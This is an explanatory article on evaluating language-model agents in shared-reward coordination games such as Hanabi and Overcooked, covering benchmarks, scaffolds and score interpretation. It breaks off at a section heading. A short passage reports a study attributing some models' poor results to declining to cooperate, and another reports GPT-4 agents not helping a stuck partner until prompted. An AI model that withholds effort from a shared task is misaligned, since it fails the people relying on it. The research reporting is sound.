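# Testing Language-Model Agents in Common-Payoff Coordination Tasks

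## What a common-payoff test is and what a failure in it can mean

In a common-payoff task, several agents act separately and all receive the same reward for every outcome. Many papers call such a task "pure coordination" or "fully cooperative". Researchers have studied for decades how independent decision-makers can coordinate their actions, and since 2023 they have also run these tasks on agents built from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested four models in four such games. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in a single card game, Hanabi.

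Interest in common-payoff tests is partly practical. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that common-payoff situations will perhaps most often arise when one person or firm deploys several AI agents on a single job. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* to coding software in which agents running on different companies' models write code together.

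To play well in such a task, an agent has to keep track of the situation and work out what its partner knows and intends, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Often it also needs a convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only because everyone follows it. And it has to choose its own action as part of a plan that includes its partner's. When a team of agents loses points, researchers want to know which of these failed, and the common payoff is supposed to let them find out.

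### Two levers

Two agents sit in separate rooms and cannot talk. Each has the same two levers, which differ only in position. If both agents pull the same lever, each receives 1; otherwise, each receives 0.

| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0 | 1 |

Each cell holds one number because both agents receive the same payoff. This is a matching game, the simplest kind of common-payoff task. It has two equilibria, "both left" and "both right". In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both equilibria have a payoff of 1, so the agents have no payoff-based reason to prefer one over the other.

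Suppose A pulls left with probability *p* and B pulls left with probability *q*. They match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If each tosses a coin, they match half the time. Favoring one side improves on this only if the partner favors the same side. If both pull left with probability 0.9, they match 82% of the time, but if A favors left and B favors right equally strongly, they match only 18% of the time.

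A and B always want the same thing, so the problem disappears if they can exchange one message. Hammond and colleagues observe that in such games generally, one agent can announce its action and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

The lever game comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which used ten unlabelled levers, so strangers choosing at random earn 1/10 on average. A language model never plays this exact version, because it reads the game as text, which has to name the levers and list them in some order. Such details can make an option a focal point, one that stands out to all agents and lets them match without communicating. They can also make a different option stand out from the one with the highest payoff. In a variant by Hayler and colleagues, one lever has a payoff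 of 1.01, slightly more than the others, while a different lever has a big red arrow, and the models split over which to choose.

### The general form

Most tasks last longer than one pull, and each agent sees only part of the situation. The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the agents' current actions.

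| Element | What it is | In the two-lever game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers, each with a role | Two |
| States | All the ways the world can stand | One, with the levers not yet pulled |
| Actions | What each agent can do at a step | Left or right |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | The game ends after one pull |
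| Observations | What each agent sees, often only part of the state | The levers, and nothing of the partner |
| Reward function | The number that a state and a combination of actions yield, the same for all agents | 1 for a match, 0 otherwise |
| Horizon and discount | The greatest number of steps, and how much less a later reward counts | One step, so no discounting |

An agent's local policy is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each action. The agents' local policies together make up the joint policy. The score of a joint policy, written J, is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

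*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the two distinctive features of a Dec-POMDP. The problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and decentralised because each agent must act using only its own observations. If each agent had its own reward function, the problem would be a partially observable stochastic game, the wider class that includes Dec-POMDPs.

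### What a loss can mean

Suppose two agents keep choosing different levers. Both receive the same payoff, so a clash of interests does not explain the loss. Either an agent lacked some ability the game required (it misread the rules, say), or both played sensibly and their choices did not match. A loss therefore does not by itself prove a lack of ability, since even two flawless reasoners who cannot communicate will choose different levers half the time if the two levers are indistinguishable.

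A larger difficulty is that the inference holds only if the agents pursue the payoff, which the rules of the game cannot guarantee. The reward function is part of the task, but an agent's goals depend on how its developers made it and on what its prompt contains.

It was fairly safe to assume that older game-playing agents played for the shared payoff. Hu and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error towards higher reward, so the payoff shaped the agents' behaviour. The language-model agents that Hayler and colleagues study are not trained on the game. They read a description of it, and one sentence of that description states the payoff. It is an assumption that they then play for the payoff, and there is some evidence against taking it for granted. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports on a collaboration task in which helping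 brought the helper no private reward, and it attributes some models' poor results to a lack of cooperation rather than competence.

Even with that gap, common-payoff games give cleaner evidence than the game most people associate with cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the usual sort of numbers, A's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
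|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns A more whatever B does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), and the same is true for B. So both defect and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. When a language model defects here, an observer learns little about its abilities. The model may have understood the table and pursued its own payoff, misread the table, or been willing to cooperate but expected its partner to defect. In the lever game, by contrast, a model trying to maximize its own payoff has no reason to choose a different lever from its partner.

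Hammond and colleagues base their classification of failures on this difference. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They count an outcome as conflict if the agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, and some other outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Such outcomes arise from a preference conflict, a situation in which agents want different outcomes and one may gain by not cooperating.

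Miscoordination in the strict sense requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Symmetric preferences are not enough, since two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have them too, but are rivals. Hammond and colleagues add that people seldom meet this standard, because even teammates may care who scores the winning point, but that a developer can more easily give several AI systems exactly the same goal.

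Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far the agents fall short of the best outcome. That measure alone would also count losses from incompetence, such as when an agent cannot follow the rules, and they treat those failures separately. That leaves cases where each agent is competent but their strategies clash, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right.

As a demonstration, they also trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on United States driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. A vision model described traffic scenes to both copies, and each chose an action. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. This shows that two agents can each act competently by their own rules and still block an emergency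 vehicle together. Because the experimenters introduced the conflict deliberately, the result does not measure how often such conflicts arise unprompted.

### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers vary the partner to find out whether a loss comes from clashing strategies. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself. In cross-play, it plays with a separately made or sampled agent. If the two have had no prior agreement, communication or practice together, the problem is called zero-shot coordination.

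Because roles can differ, Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* as an average over both seatings:

cross-play(*i*, *j*) = ½ × [J(*i* in seat 1, *j* in seat 2) + J(*j* in seat 1, *i* in seat 2)]

The self-play score is J with the same agent in both seats. For a pair of different agents, take the mean of their two self-play scores. The distance from the best possible score then splits into two parts:

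best possible − cross-play = (best possible − self-play) + (self-play − cross-play)

The left bracket is the self-play shortfall, and the right bracket is the further loss with an unfamiliar partner. The two-lever game shows why it is useful to separate them. If one agent always pulls left and another always pulls right, each scores 1 with its own copy and they score 0 together, so the self-play shortfall is 0 and the whole loss of 1 appears in cross-play. Two coin-tossing agents score ½ with copies of themselves and ½ with each other, so their whole loss of ½ is self-play shortfall and they lose nothing more with a new partner. Someone who saw only the cross-play scores could tell that the coin-tossers did better, but not why.

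The self-play shortfall does not reliably measure lack of ability, nor the rest clashing conventions, for several reasons. One is that the best self-play score may be out of reach for strangers. Hu and colleagues show this by changing one of their ten levers so that it is worth 0.9 instead of 1. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1, and score 1 with themselves. Strangers who try the same have no way to tell the nine levers apart, so they score 1/9 on average, about 0.11. Strangers who both see this choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one of its kind, and score 0.9 every time. These agents show a self-play shortfall of 0.1 against the best possible score of 1, but only because they sensibly choose the lever that a careful partner would expect. Hayler and colleagues' Cat and Dog game has the same structure, with 10 points for partners who share a signal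 and a safe 5 for those who do not.

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so two copies of one model in different roles can have incompatible strategies. Hayler and colleagues find that this sometimes happens. When it does, miscoordination lowers the self-play score too. A drop in score from self-play to cross-play is also harder to interpret when the partners differ in ability. In Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi games, mixed pairs scored between the self-play scores of the weaker and the stronger model, so a strong model's drop in cross-play may reflect only a weak partner.

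### Hanabi

Hanabi is the common-payoff game researchers use most often to combine hidden information with limited communication. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI and set out its rules in *The Hanabi Challenge*.

Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5 in order. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four cards in larger games. The cards face outwards, so players see every hand except their own.

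On a turn a player does one of three things.

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one other player's hand that match. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token. The player then draws a new card.
- Play a card. If it comes next on its colour's stack, it stays there, and a completed stack also returns a token. If it does not fit, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

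The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. Each card on a stack counts one point, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Ramesh and colleagues, like much of the earlier research, let such a team keep its points, so a team that loses its third life with 14 cards on the stacks scores 14 instead of 0. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rule. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) notes that some deals make 25 impossible even for players who could see every card and the order of the deck, so the gap between a team's score and 25 somewhat overstates its mistakes.

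Hints are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game: the 8 it starts with, up to 17 from discards and 4 from completed stacks. To fully identify the 25 cards it wants to play, the team would need to know the colour and rank of each. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

In one of their examples, it is Ann's turn (the names are added here), and she sees a red 1 and a yellow 1 among Ben's cards. The red 1 is playable because no red card is on the table yet. The yellow 1 is useless because the yellow stack already has one. If Ann says "these two are 1s", Ben still cannot tell which card to play. If she says "this one is red", he literally learns only the card's colour, not its rank. But he can ask why she used a token on that card, especially if he sees that she passed over another player's playable blue 1.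 He can sensibly infer that the red card is playable now and must therefore be a 1. He may even conclude that Ann avoided naming the rank because he holds another 1 that cannot be played.

The hint works if Ben knows the state of the stacks, considers what Ann can see, and reads her choice as she meant it. If he loses track of the stacks or doesn't consider why she gave the hint, he lacks an ability. If he reasons well but follows a convention in which a colour hint means "keep this card", he holds on to the red 1 and the token is wasted. The score alone doesn't show which kind of mistake he made.

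Swapping partners helps to separate them. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time, varying the network design and the random starting point. In two-player games the agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Self-play fell only 1.03 points short of a perfect 25, while changing partners lowered the average by another 21.45. The agents could play Hanabi, but the paper describes how they had learned different meanings for the same hint. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

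### From a language model to a player

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no hand of cards and no memory of the game from one call to the next. The software that lets it play, including its prompts, memory and tools, is the scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness.

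The scaffold that Agashe and colleagues built has three parts. Memory stores the rules, a text description of what the player currently sees, and the player's earlier actions. The reasoning part sends this text to the model, which analyzes the position and picks an action from a list. Grounding then translates an answer such as "Reveal Bob's Red Color Cards" into a move that the game program accepts, and filters out impossible moves. The cycle repeats each turn. For Hanabi, where three wrong plays end the game, Agashe and colleagues added a step in which the model checks its chosen move for fatal errors, and they also tried one in which it first interprets its partner's latest action.

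Hayler and colleagues test both text agents, which call the model for every action, and code agents, for which the model reads the game description once and writes a program that specifies how every seat plays. In self-play, such a program plays with a partner it was written to fit. Ramesh and colleagues instead give each seat in a Hanabi team its own independent instance of the same model, with no central program directing the team.

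A score therefore describes a model inside a particular scaffold, which can supply an ability the model lacks or withhold information it needs. In SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 6 out of 25 in two-player Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from the same model with a simple prompt. They point out that SPIN-Bench did not report how many games or which random deals it used, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompt and how much from the deals.

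## The LLM-Coordination benchmark: understanding the task, reading the partner, planning together

A team's total score gives little idea of what went wrong, so Agashe and colleagues had language models play four complete common-payoff games and also answer multiple-choice questions about single positions from those games. Each question tests one of three abilities. Environment comprehension means working out facts from the rules and the current position. Theory of mind here means inferring what the partner intends and needs. Joint planning means choosing the next action that best serves the team.

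The first version of the paper, in 2023, looked at five aspects of coordination, including whether an agent gives its partner explicit help. Agashe and colleagues introduced the three abilities and the question set in 2024, and the final version appeared in 2025. Some scores changed between versions. The four models that played the games were OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

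### Four games

One of the games is Hanabi, in which players see every hand except their own. Another is Overcooked, a video game that Micah Carroll and colleagues turned into a research environment in 2019. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions into a cooker, wait 20 time steps for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Unlike Hanabi players, both cooks can see everything. The difficulty comes from the five layouts, which differ in where the onions, plates and cookers are and how much room the cooks have to pass each other. Sometimes neither cook can make soup alone. In one position from the question set, Alice can reach onions and plates but no cooker, while Bob can reach the cookers but no onions or plates, so she has to hand him everything across a shared counter.

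Agashe and colleagues built the remaining two games. In Collab Capture, two agents chase an adversary through a set of rooms. Buttons in some rooms open and close doors in others, and only the agents can use them. In one of the four starting scenarios, the agents have to close in from both sides. In another, one agent does better to give up the chase and open a door for its partner. In Collab Escape, the adversary chases the agents, who must repair two generators in different rooms to open an exit. Both agents win if either gets out, and both lose if the adversary catches either of them. An agent may therefore do best by luring the adversary away while its partner finishes a repair.

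### How much the scaffold does

The scaffold has the three parts described earlier (memory, reasoning and grounding), and its code handles much of the task. Since language models read maps poorly, the Overcooked scaffold describes the kitchen in text, telling the model, for example, that a cooker is six steps away and that Bob is blocking it. The model picks an action such as "place onion in cooker 0", and the code finds a path and moves the agent along it. In the 2023 version, the code also solved part of the small coordination problem of getting past someone in a narrow kitchen. When both cooks wanted the same spot, it either asked the model for another action or moved an agent away.

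In Hanabi, the text lists which colours and ranks each of the player's own cards could still have, and does the same for the partner's cards from the partner's point of view. It also names the next playable card on every stack, because Agashe and colleagues found that models often miscounted. The model therefore does not need to remember old hints or work out what its partner literally knows, but it still has to interpret why the partner gave a particular hint.

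The Hanabi player also has the two extra steps mentioned earlier. The theory-of-mind step interprets the partner's last action and suggests which hint to give next. The verification step blocks any move that the model, on rechecking, judges would break the rules or end the game immediately. Agashe and colleagues also used the theory-of-mind step in Collab Escape and Collab Capture, but not in Overcooked, where they expected little benefit for the extra time and cost.

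### Scores in the games

The Overcooked baselines come from Carroll and colleagues, who trained agents specifically for the game. One agent learned by reinforcement learning in self-play, and another by population-based training, which trains a group of agents side by side and builds on the better ones. The language models had no training on the game. The table gives average self-play scores, rounded to whole points.

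| Layout | Self-play training | Population-based training | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 199 | 217 | 173 | 160 | 47 | 33 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 167 | 190 | 260 | 167 | 200 | 47 |
| Coordination Ring | 191 | 174 | 140 | 67 | 113 | 40 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 170 | 180 | 120 | 47 | 67 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 100 | 53 |

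GPT-4-turbo beat both trained agents on three of the five layouts and trailed both on Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Agashe and colleagues write that it outperforms or matches the trained agents overall. That is fair for the average, since GPT-4-turbo scored 183 points per layout and the population-trained agent scored 178. But the lead depends entirely on Asymmetric Advantages, and over the other four layouts GPT-4-turbo averaged 163 and the population-trained agent 175. Even Mixtral, which could barely play Hanabi, beat both trained agents on Asymmetric Advantages, so the baselines there were probably weak.

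A good Overcooked score is also little evidence that a model can read its partner. Agashe and colleagues removed the partner's location and what the partner was carrying from the text given to the model, and performance hardly changed. In Cramped Room, for example, deliveries fell by one. In most positions, the model could choose a sensible next step from the state of the kitchen alone.

The 2023 version includes an experiment that the published paper leaves out. It added two Overcooked layouts, Locked and Gated Delivery, in which a cook sometimes has to open a gate for a waiting partner. With the usual prompt, agents built on GPT-4 scored 160 in Locked and 0 in Gated Delivery. After Agashe and colleagues added an instruction to help the partner when the situation demanded it, the scores rose to 240 and 180. Population-based training reached about 176 and 179. The model could therefore open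 gates and see when its partner was stuck, but in Gated Delivery it did not help until the prompt mentioned helping, even though every delivery rewarded both cooks.

In Hanabi, the trained agents scored far higher than the language models. Three reinforcement-learning methods averaged between 23.92 and 24.10 points out of 25, while GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.33, GPT-4o 8.33, GPT-3.5-turbo 1.33 and Mixtral 0.33. Agashe and colleagues then removed the extra steps from GPT-4-turbo's scaffold.

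| GPT-4-turbo in Hanabi | Average score | Games ended by losing all three lives |
|---|---|---|
| With theory-of-mind step and verification | 13.33 | None |
| With verification only | 10.33 | None |
| With neither | 4.33 | All |

Verification added six points and the theory-of-mind step added three. So the larger gain came from checking the player's own move, which has nothing to do with the partner. The bare model lost many points through misplays. The 2024 version gave it 0.0 instead of 4.33, most likely because that version applied the published rule that a team with no lives left scores nothing.

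The three-point gain from the theory-of-mind step is harder to interpret. That step also suggests the next hint, which is part of planning, so the gain may not come purely from understanding the partner better. The averages are also all whole numbers divided by three, which suggests only three games per setting, and three random deals can easily favour one version of an agent.

The published results for the two chase games have the names of the measures swapped. The Collab Escape column is headed "Capture Rate" and the Collab Capture column "Escape Rate". The names of the games are in the right place, as Mixtral's 0.92 in the Collab Capture column confirms. Three trials of each scenario make six games of Collab Escape and twelve of Collab Capture, and 0.92 is 11 out of 12, a rate that six games cannot produce.

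The results, correctly read, show that GPT-4-turbo escaped in five of six games of Collab Escape with the theory-of-mind step and in three of six without it. In Collab Capture it caught the adversary every time with or without the step, though the step cut the average from 4.75 turns to 3.5. Agashe and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to how closely an agent must attend to its partner's needs. In Collab Capture an agent can work out the right move from everyone's positions, while in Collab Escape it may have to put itself at risk for its partner. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in Collab Escape is a difference of only two escapes in six games.

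### One position, three questions

Agashe and colleagues picked 66 positions by hand for the question set: 28 from Hanabi, 25 from Overcooked and 13 from the two chase games. They looked for awkward positions in which a player has to think about the partner, and dropped any that seemed ambiguous. Each position comes with one question per ability, for a total of 198.

In one Overcooked position, the model plays Alice, who is holding an onion next to a shared counter. Bob stands at cooker 0 with empty hands and can reach the same counter without moving. Cooker 0 contains one of the three onions it needs, and cooker 1 is empty. Alice would have to walk six steps to cooker 0, with Bob in the way, or seven to cooker 1.

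| Ability | Question | What Alice has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment comprehension | How many onions does cooker 0 still need? | Three minus one is two |
| Theory of mind | What action does Bob intend to take? (13 options) | Whether Bob will fetch an onion or a plate, wait, or take something from the counter |
| Joint planning | What is the best next action? (9 options) | Whether to carry the onion to a cooker or put it on the counter for Bob |

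Agashe and colleagues print the theory-of-mind question and the list of legal actions for this position. They print the environment question for another kitchen, but it fits here equally well. They give no answer key. The sensible plan seems to be for Alice to put her onion on the shared counter, from which Bob can drop it straight into the cooker. This saves her the walk and him a seven-step trip to the free onion dispenser.

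The plan works only if Bob picks up the onion. If he has already decided to fetch one himself, Alice's stays on the counter. His intention depends in turn on whether he expects Alice to hand hers over. The theory-of-mind and planning questions are therefore hard to answer separately, and a model that misjudges Bob may get both wrong.

Some theory-of-mind questions are cleaner, such as one about a Hanabi position with all five stacks empty. Bob holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4, and has had no hints. The model has to choose a hint that lets him know to play a card. "Rank 1" identifies only the white 1, and any 1 is playable on an empty stack. "White" identifies two cards, so Bob can't tell which to play. To choose correctly, the model has to consider what Bob would conclude from each hint.

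Another printed Hanabi question is about what Alice can infer from Bob's previous action, but the text does not list that action. It shows that the white stack is ready for the 5 and that Alice knows one of her cards is the white 5. Playing that card looks like the right answer, and a player who ignored Bob would also choose it. If the answer key lists that move, the question tests whether the model can read the position, although the benchmark counts it towards theory of mind.

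### What the question scores can support

Agashe and colleagues asked models from five families, including Meta's Llama 2, each question three times. Most did best on environment comprehension, where GPT-4-turbo got more than 80% right. The 2024 version reports a theory-of-mind score of 54% for GPT-4-turbo. Scores were lowest on joint planning, where even the best model scored under 40% and some of the open models did worse than random guessing.

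Agashe and colleagues conclude that the models understand their surroundings well but are weaker at reading partners and planning with them. The order of the scores fits this, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the questions have different numbers of options. The two environment questions printed in the paper have five and three options, so guessing would be right 20% or 33% of the time. For planning, the model chooses among all the legal actions. The Hanabi position printed in full has 16, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The study reports a random baseline, and comparing how far scores are from that baseline is fairer than comparing the raw percentages.

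The low planning score may not show a planning problem at all. To choose the best joint action, a model first has to understand the position and its partner. If GPT-4-turbo gets the position right 80% of the time and the partner right 54% of the time, and these successes are independent, it gets both right in 0.80 × 0.54 = 43% of positions. A model that planned perfectly but made those errors would choose the best action only about 43% of the time, plus some lucky guesses. GPT-4-turbo's actual score was not far below that. The independence assumption is crude, and getting one question right does not mean that a model has understood everything else in the position. Still, the calculation shows that an average under 40% is compatible with only a small weakness in planning itself.

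All three questions concern the same position, so one could count planning answers only where the model had answered the other two correctly. A low score on that subset would be much better evidence of a planning weakness than a low average across all planning questions. The published paper reports only the average for each type of question.

Agashe and colleagues also compared the four game-playing models' question scores with their game results. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

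| Question type | Overcooked | Hanabi | Collab Capture | Collab Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment comprehension | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Theory of mind | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Joint planning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

LLM-Coordination notes that theory of mind correlates more strongly with performance in Hanabi than in Overcooked, and takes this as support for the view that Hanabi demands more of it. But the same is true of environment comprehension. Theory of mind is the weakest of the three predictors in every game, even Hanabi, which was chosen because it depends on understanding a partner.

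Four models are too few to support either reading. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.85 from four data points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to almost 1. The correlations would also probably be high whatever the questions measured, because a stronger model tends to do better at most things. GPT-4-turbo led the other three by a wide margin in Hanabi, and with so few points, one strong model can produce a high correlation on its own.

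### Unfamiliar partners

Agashe and colleagues then paired GPT-4-turbo with partners it had not played before. In Overcooked, the partners were programs trained to imitate recorded human players. GPT-4-turbo played once from each starting position on each layout. It outscored a reinforcement-learning agent trained to work with human-like partners in nine of the ten comparisons. Its results were mixed compared with Hidden-Utility Self-play, a method designed for unfamiliar partners. On the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Hidden-Utility Self-play scored 300 and 217 from the two starting positions, while GPT-4-turbo scored 180 and 200.

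Agashe and colleagues call the language-model agents robust to unseen partners, and they were more robust than the older agents. But GPT-4-turbo's average score across the five layouts still fell from 183 with a copy of itself to 144 with the human imitators. The biggest drop was in Forced Coordination, from 180 to an average of 100. A clumsy partner or clashing habits could account for much of this, and these scores do not separate the two.

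The Overcooked test is also not a pure case of zero-shot coordination. The prompt includes a list of conventions and the words "We have agreed to follow" them. Agashe and colleagues used the same prompts in self-play and cross-play, so even a model paired with an unfamiliar partner was told that the two had an agreement.

In Hanabi, the unfamiliar partners were OBL-1 and OBL-4, two agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which teaches agents to give and read hints by their literal content, without private codes. For comparison, Agashe and colleagues paired the same partners with agents trained by the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the reinforcement-learning method whose agents had developed conflicting codes in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

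| Agent | With its own copy | With OBL-1 | With OBL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |

SAD lost more than half its points with either partner, while GPT-4-turbo stayed close to its self-play score. The fall in SAD's score is large enough to take seriously, and it matches what Hu and colleagues found with many more pairings. The comparison between SAD and GPT-4-turbo is less certain because each average comes from three games, and their ranges overlap with OBL-1, where the margins are ±4.00 for SAD and ±2.94 for GPT-4-turbo. The 2024 version also gave different figures for SAD (22.00, 11.66 and 5.33) but the same ones for GPT-4-turbo.

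GPT-4-turbo's steady score has at least two possible explanations besides adaptability. First, the Off-Belief Learning agents may have been skilled enough to make up for points lost to misunderstandings. They average about 24 points with copies of themselves, so GPT-4-turbo was exchanging a mediocre partner for an excellent one. Second, these agents were unusually easy to understand because their hints had only their literal meaning. A partner with its own conventions would have been a harder test.

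Hayler and colleagues object to this kind of evidence more generally. They argue that earlier studies relied on specialised scaffolds that independently built agents are unlikely to share, and that games such as Overcooked are too complex to isolate basic coordination skills. Using generic scaffolds and much simpler games, they found that newer models do fail with unfamiliar partners.

### Later tests of the same abilities

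No later run of the 198 questions seems to have been published, so we have no direct measure of how much newer models have improved on them. The nearest equivalent is a test in *ToM2Vec* (2026), which gives a language-model agent a learned numerical representation of its partner. Agents played Overcooked better with this representation, but they might only have learned to use information that correlates with the partner's actions. To check, *ToM2Vec* asks agents directly about the partner's beliefs, desires and actions, with 300 samples for each kind of question and six options to choose from. One comparison method, "Language ToM", answered between 46.7% and 61.3% correctly, depending on the kind of question. This is well above the 17% or so expected from guessing, but still includes many mistakes about the partner. The new method beat the next-best one by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The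 questions differ from those of Agashe and colleagues, so these percentages cannot show progress since GPT-4-turbo's 54%.

A model may also answer questions about its partner correctly but fail to use the answers. GPT-4o did well on the theory-of-mind questions in Agashe and colleagues' set but scored only 8.33 in Hanabi. *EnactToM* (2026) examines this gap with 300 household tasks in which agents see different things and can exchange only limited messages. It measures both whether the agents finish each task and whether they can answer questions about what their partners know. On the hardest tasks, seven leading models all scored zero on a measure that requires success in all three attempts. New tasks are developed from the models' own failures, so these scores partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. The more informative result is that models could often report what a partner knew but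 then failed to act on it.

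## Hanabi: inferring hidden cards and remembering what was inferred

When GPT-4-turbo scored 13.33 in Hanabi, Agashe and colleagues' code listed the colours and ranks that each hidden card could still have. Human players get no such list, so they have to draw conclusions from each hint, remember them for the rest of the game, and choose a move. Ramesh and colleagues varied how much of this work the software did to find out where language models lose points.

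The researchers tested 17 models from eight developers, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Eight were reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Each model played ten games at each team size, for a total of 40 games in each of the two main conditions. Every model faced the same ten shuffles of the deck, so a lucky deal could not favour one over another.

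### One hand under three conditions

The conditions are called Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft. One of the prompts includes an example hand with a red 2, a blue 4 and a white 2. Suppose Ben holds these cards and Ann marks the first and third as 2s. Because a hint has to mark every matching card, Ben also learns that the middle card is not a 2. Some turns later, Ann marks the middle card as blue. The blue stack has only its 1, so the team needs the blue 2. Ben can tell from the first hint that his blue card is not the 2, and playing it would lose the team a life.

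| Condition | What Ben's prompt contains about the middle card | What Ben still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Blue, rank unknown | Work out from the two marked 2s that the first hint passed this card over |
| Sherlock | Blue, and a 1, 3, 4 or 5 | See that this rules out the blue 2, and leave the card alone |
| Mycroft | Blue, rank unknown, and Ben's own notes from his last turn | Have written "not a 2" after the first hint, copied it forward each turn, and combined it with "blue" |

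The Watson prompt, meant as a lower bound, describes the position, the visible cards and the direct hints each player has received, and gives a few lines of advice. For the Sherlock prompt, the game engine adds everything that follows from past hints, including what each partner can rule out. Ramesh and colleagues also add strategy advice and tell the model to calculate probabilities.

Mycroft keeps the advice but removes the engine's deductions. The agent also no longer sees which hints its partners have received, so it has to keep notes on every hand, a total of 20 cards in a five-player game. On each turn it receives the position from the previous turn, along with the notes it made then, its ratings of the possible moves, and the move it chose with its reasons. Ramesh and colleagues could not supply the full record of a player's turns because in games of more than 30 turns it would not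 fit into the models' input.

The more useful comparison is between Sherlock, where the engine makes and remembers the deductions, and Mycroft, where the agent has to do both. If a team plays badly in Sherlock, its problem is using the information, and any further loss in Mycroft comes from having to make and remember the deductions. The separation isn't perfect, since Mycroft also makes the task longer. For one small model that Ramesh and colleagues measured, the Mycroft prompts were about twice as long as the Sherlock prompts. Watson and Sherlock are harder to compare because they differ in both the deductions and the advice.

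### How many points the deductions are worth

Reasoning models generally scored above 13 out of 25, even in Watson, while non-reasoning models generally scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, and xAI's Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 with three players in Sherlock. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23. Specialised programs that search through possible continuations score above 23 when playing with copies of themselves. R3D2, a trained agent that can play in teams of any size, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

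Only four reasoning models played in Mycroft, where they kept their own notes. Compared with Sherlock, this lowered o3's score by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini's by about 2.1, and o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 3.7 each.

Even so, note-keeping explains only a minority of the missing points. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 in Mycroft, which implies about 17.0 in Sherlock. It therefore fell about 8 points short of the perfect score of 25 when it was given the engine's deductions, and lost about 2 more without them. For o4-mini, the shortfall was 10 points and the further loss was 3.7. Some deals cannot be completed, so part of each shortfall was unavoidable, but specialised agents get much closer to 25.

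The remaining loss covers several kinds of mistake. The engine's deductions come only from hints, so the agent still has to account for discards and the cards it can see in other hands. It also has to weigh risks and work out why its partner chose a particular hint, since the engine supplies only the hint's literal meaning.

### A deduction lost between turns

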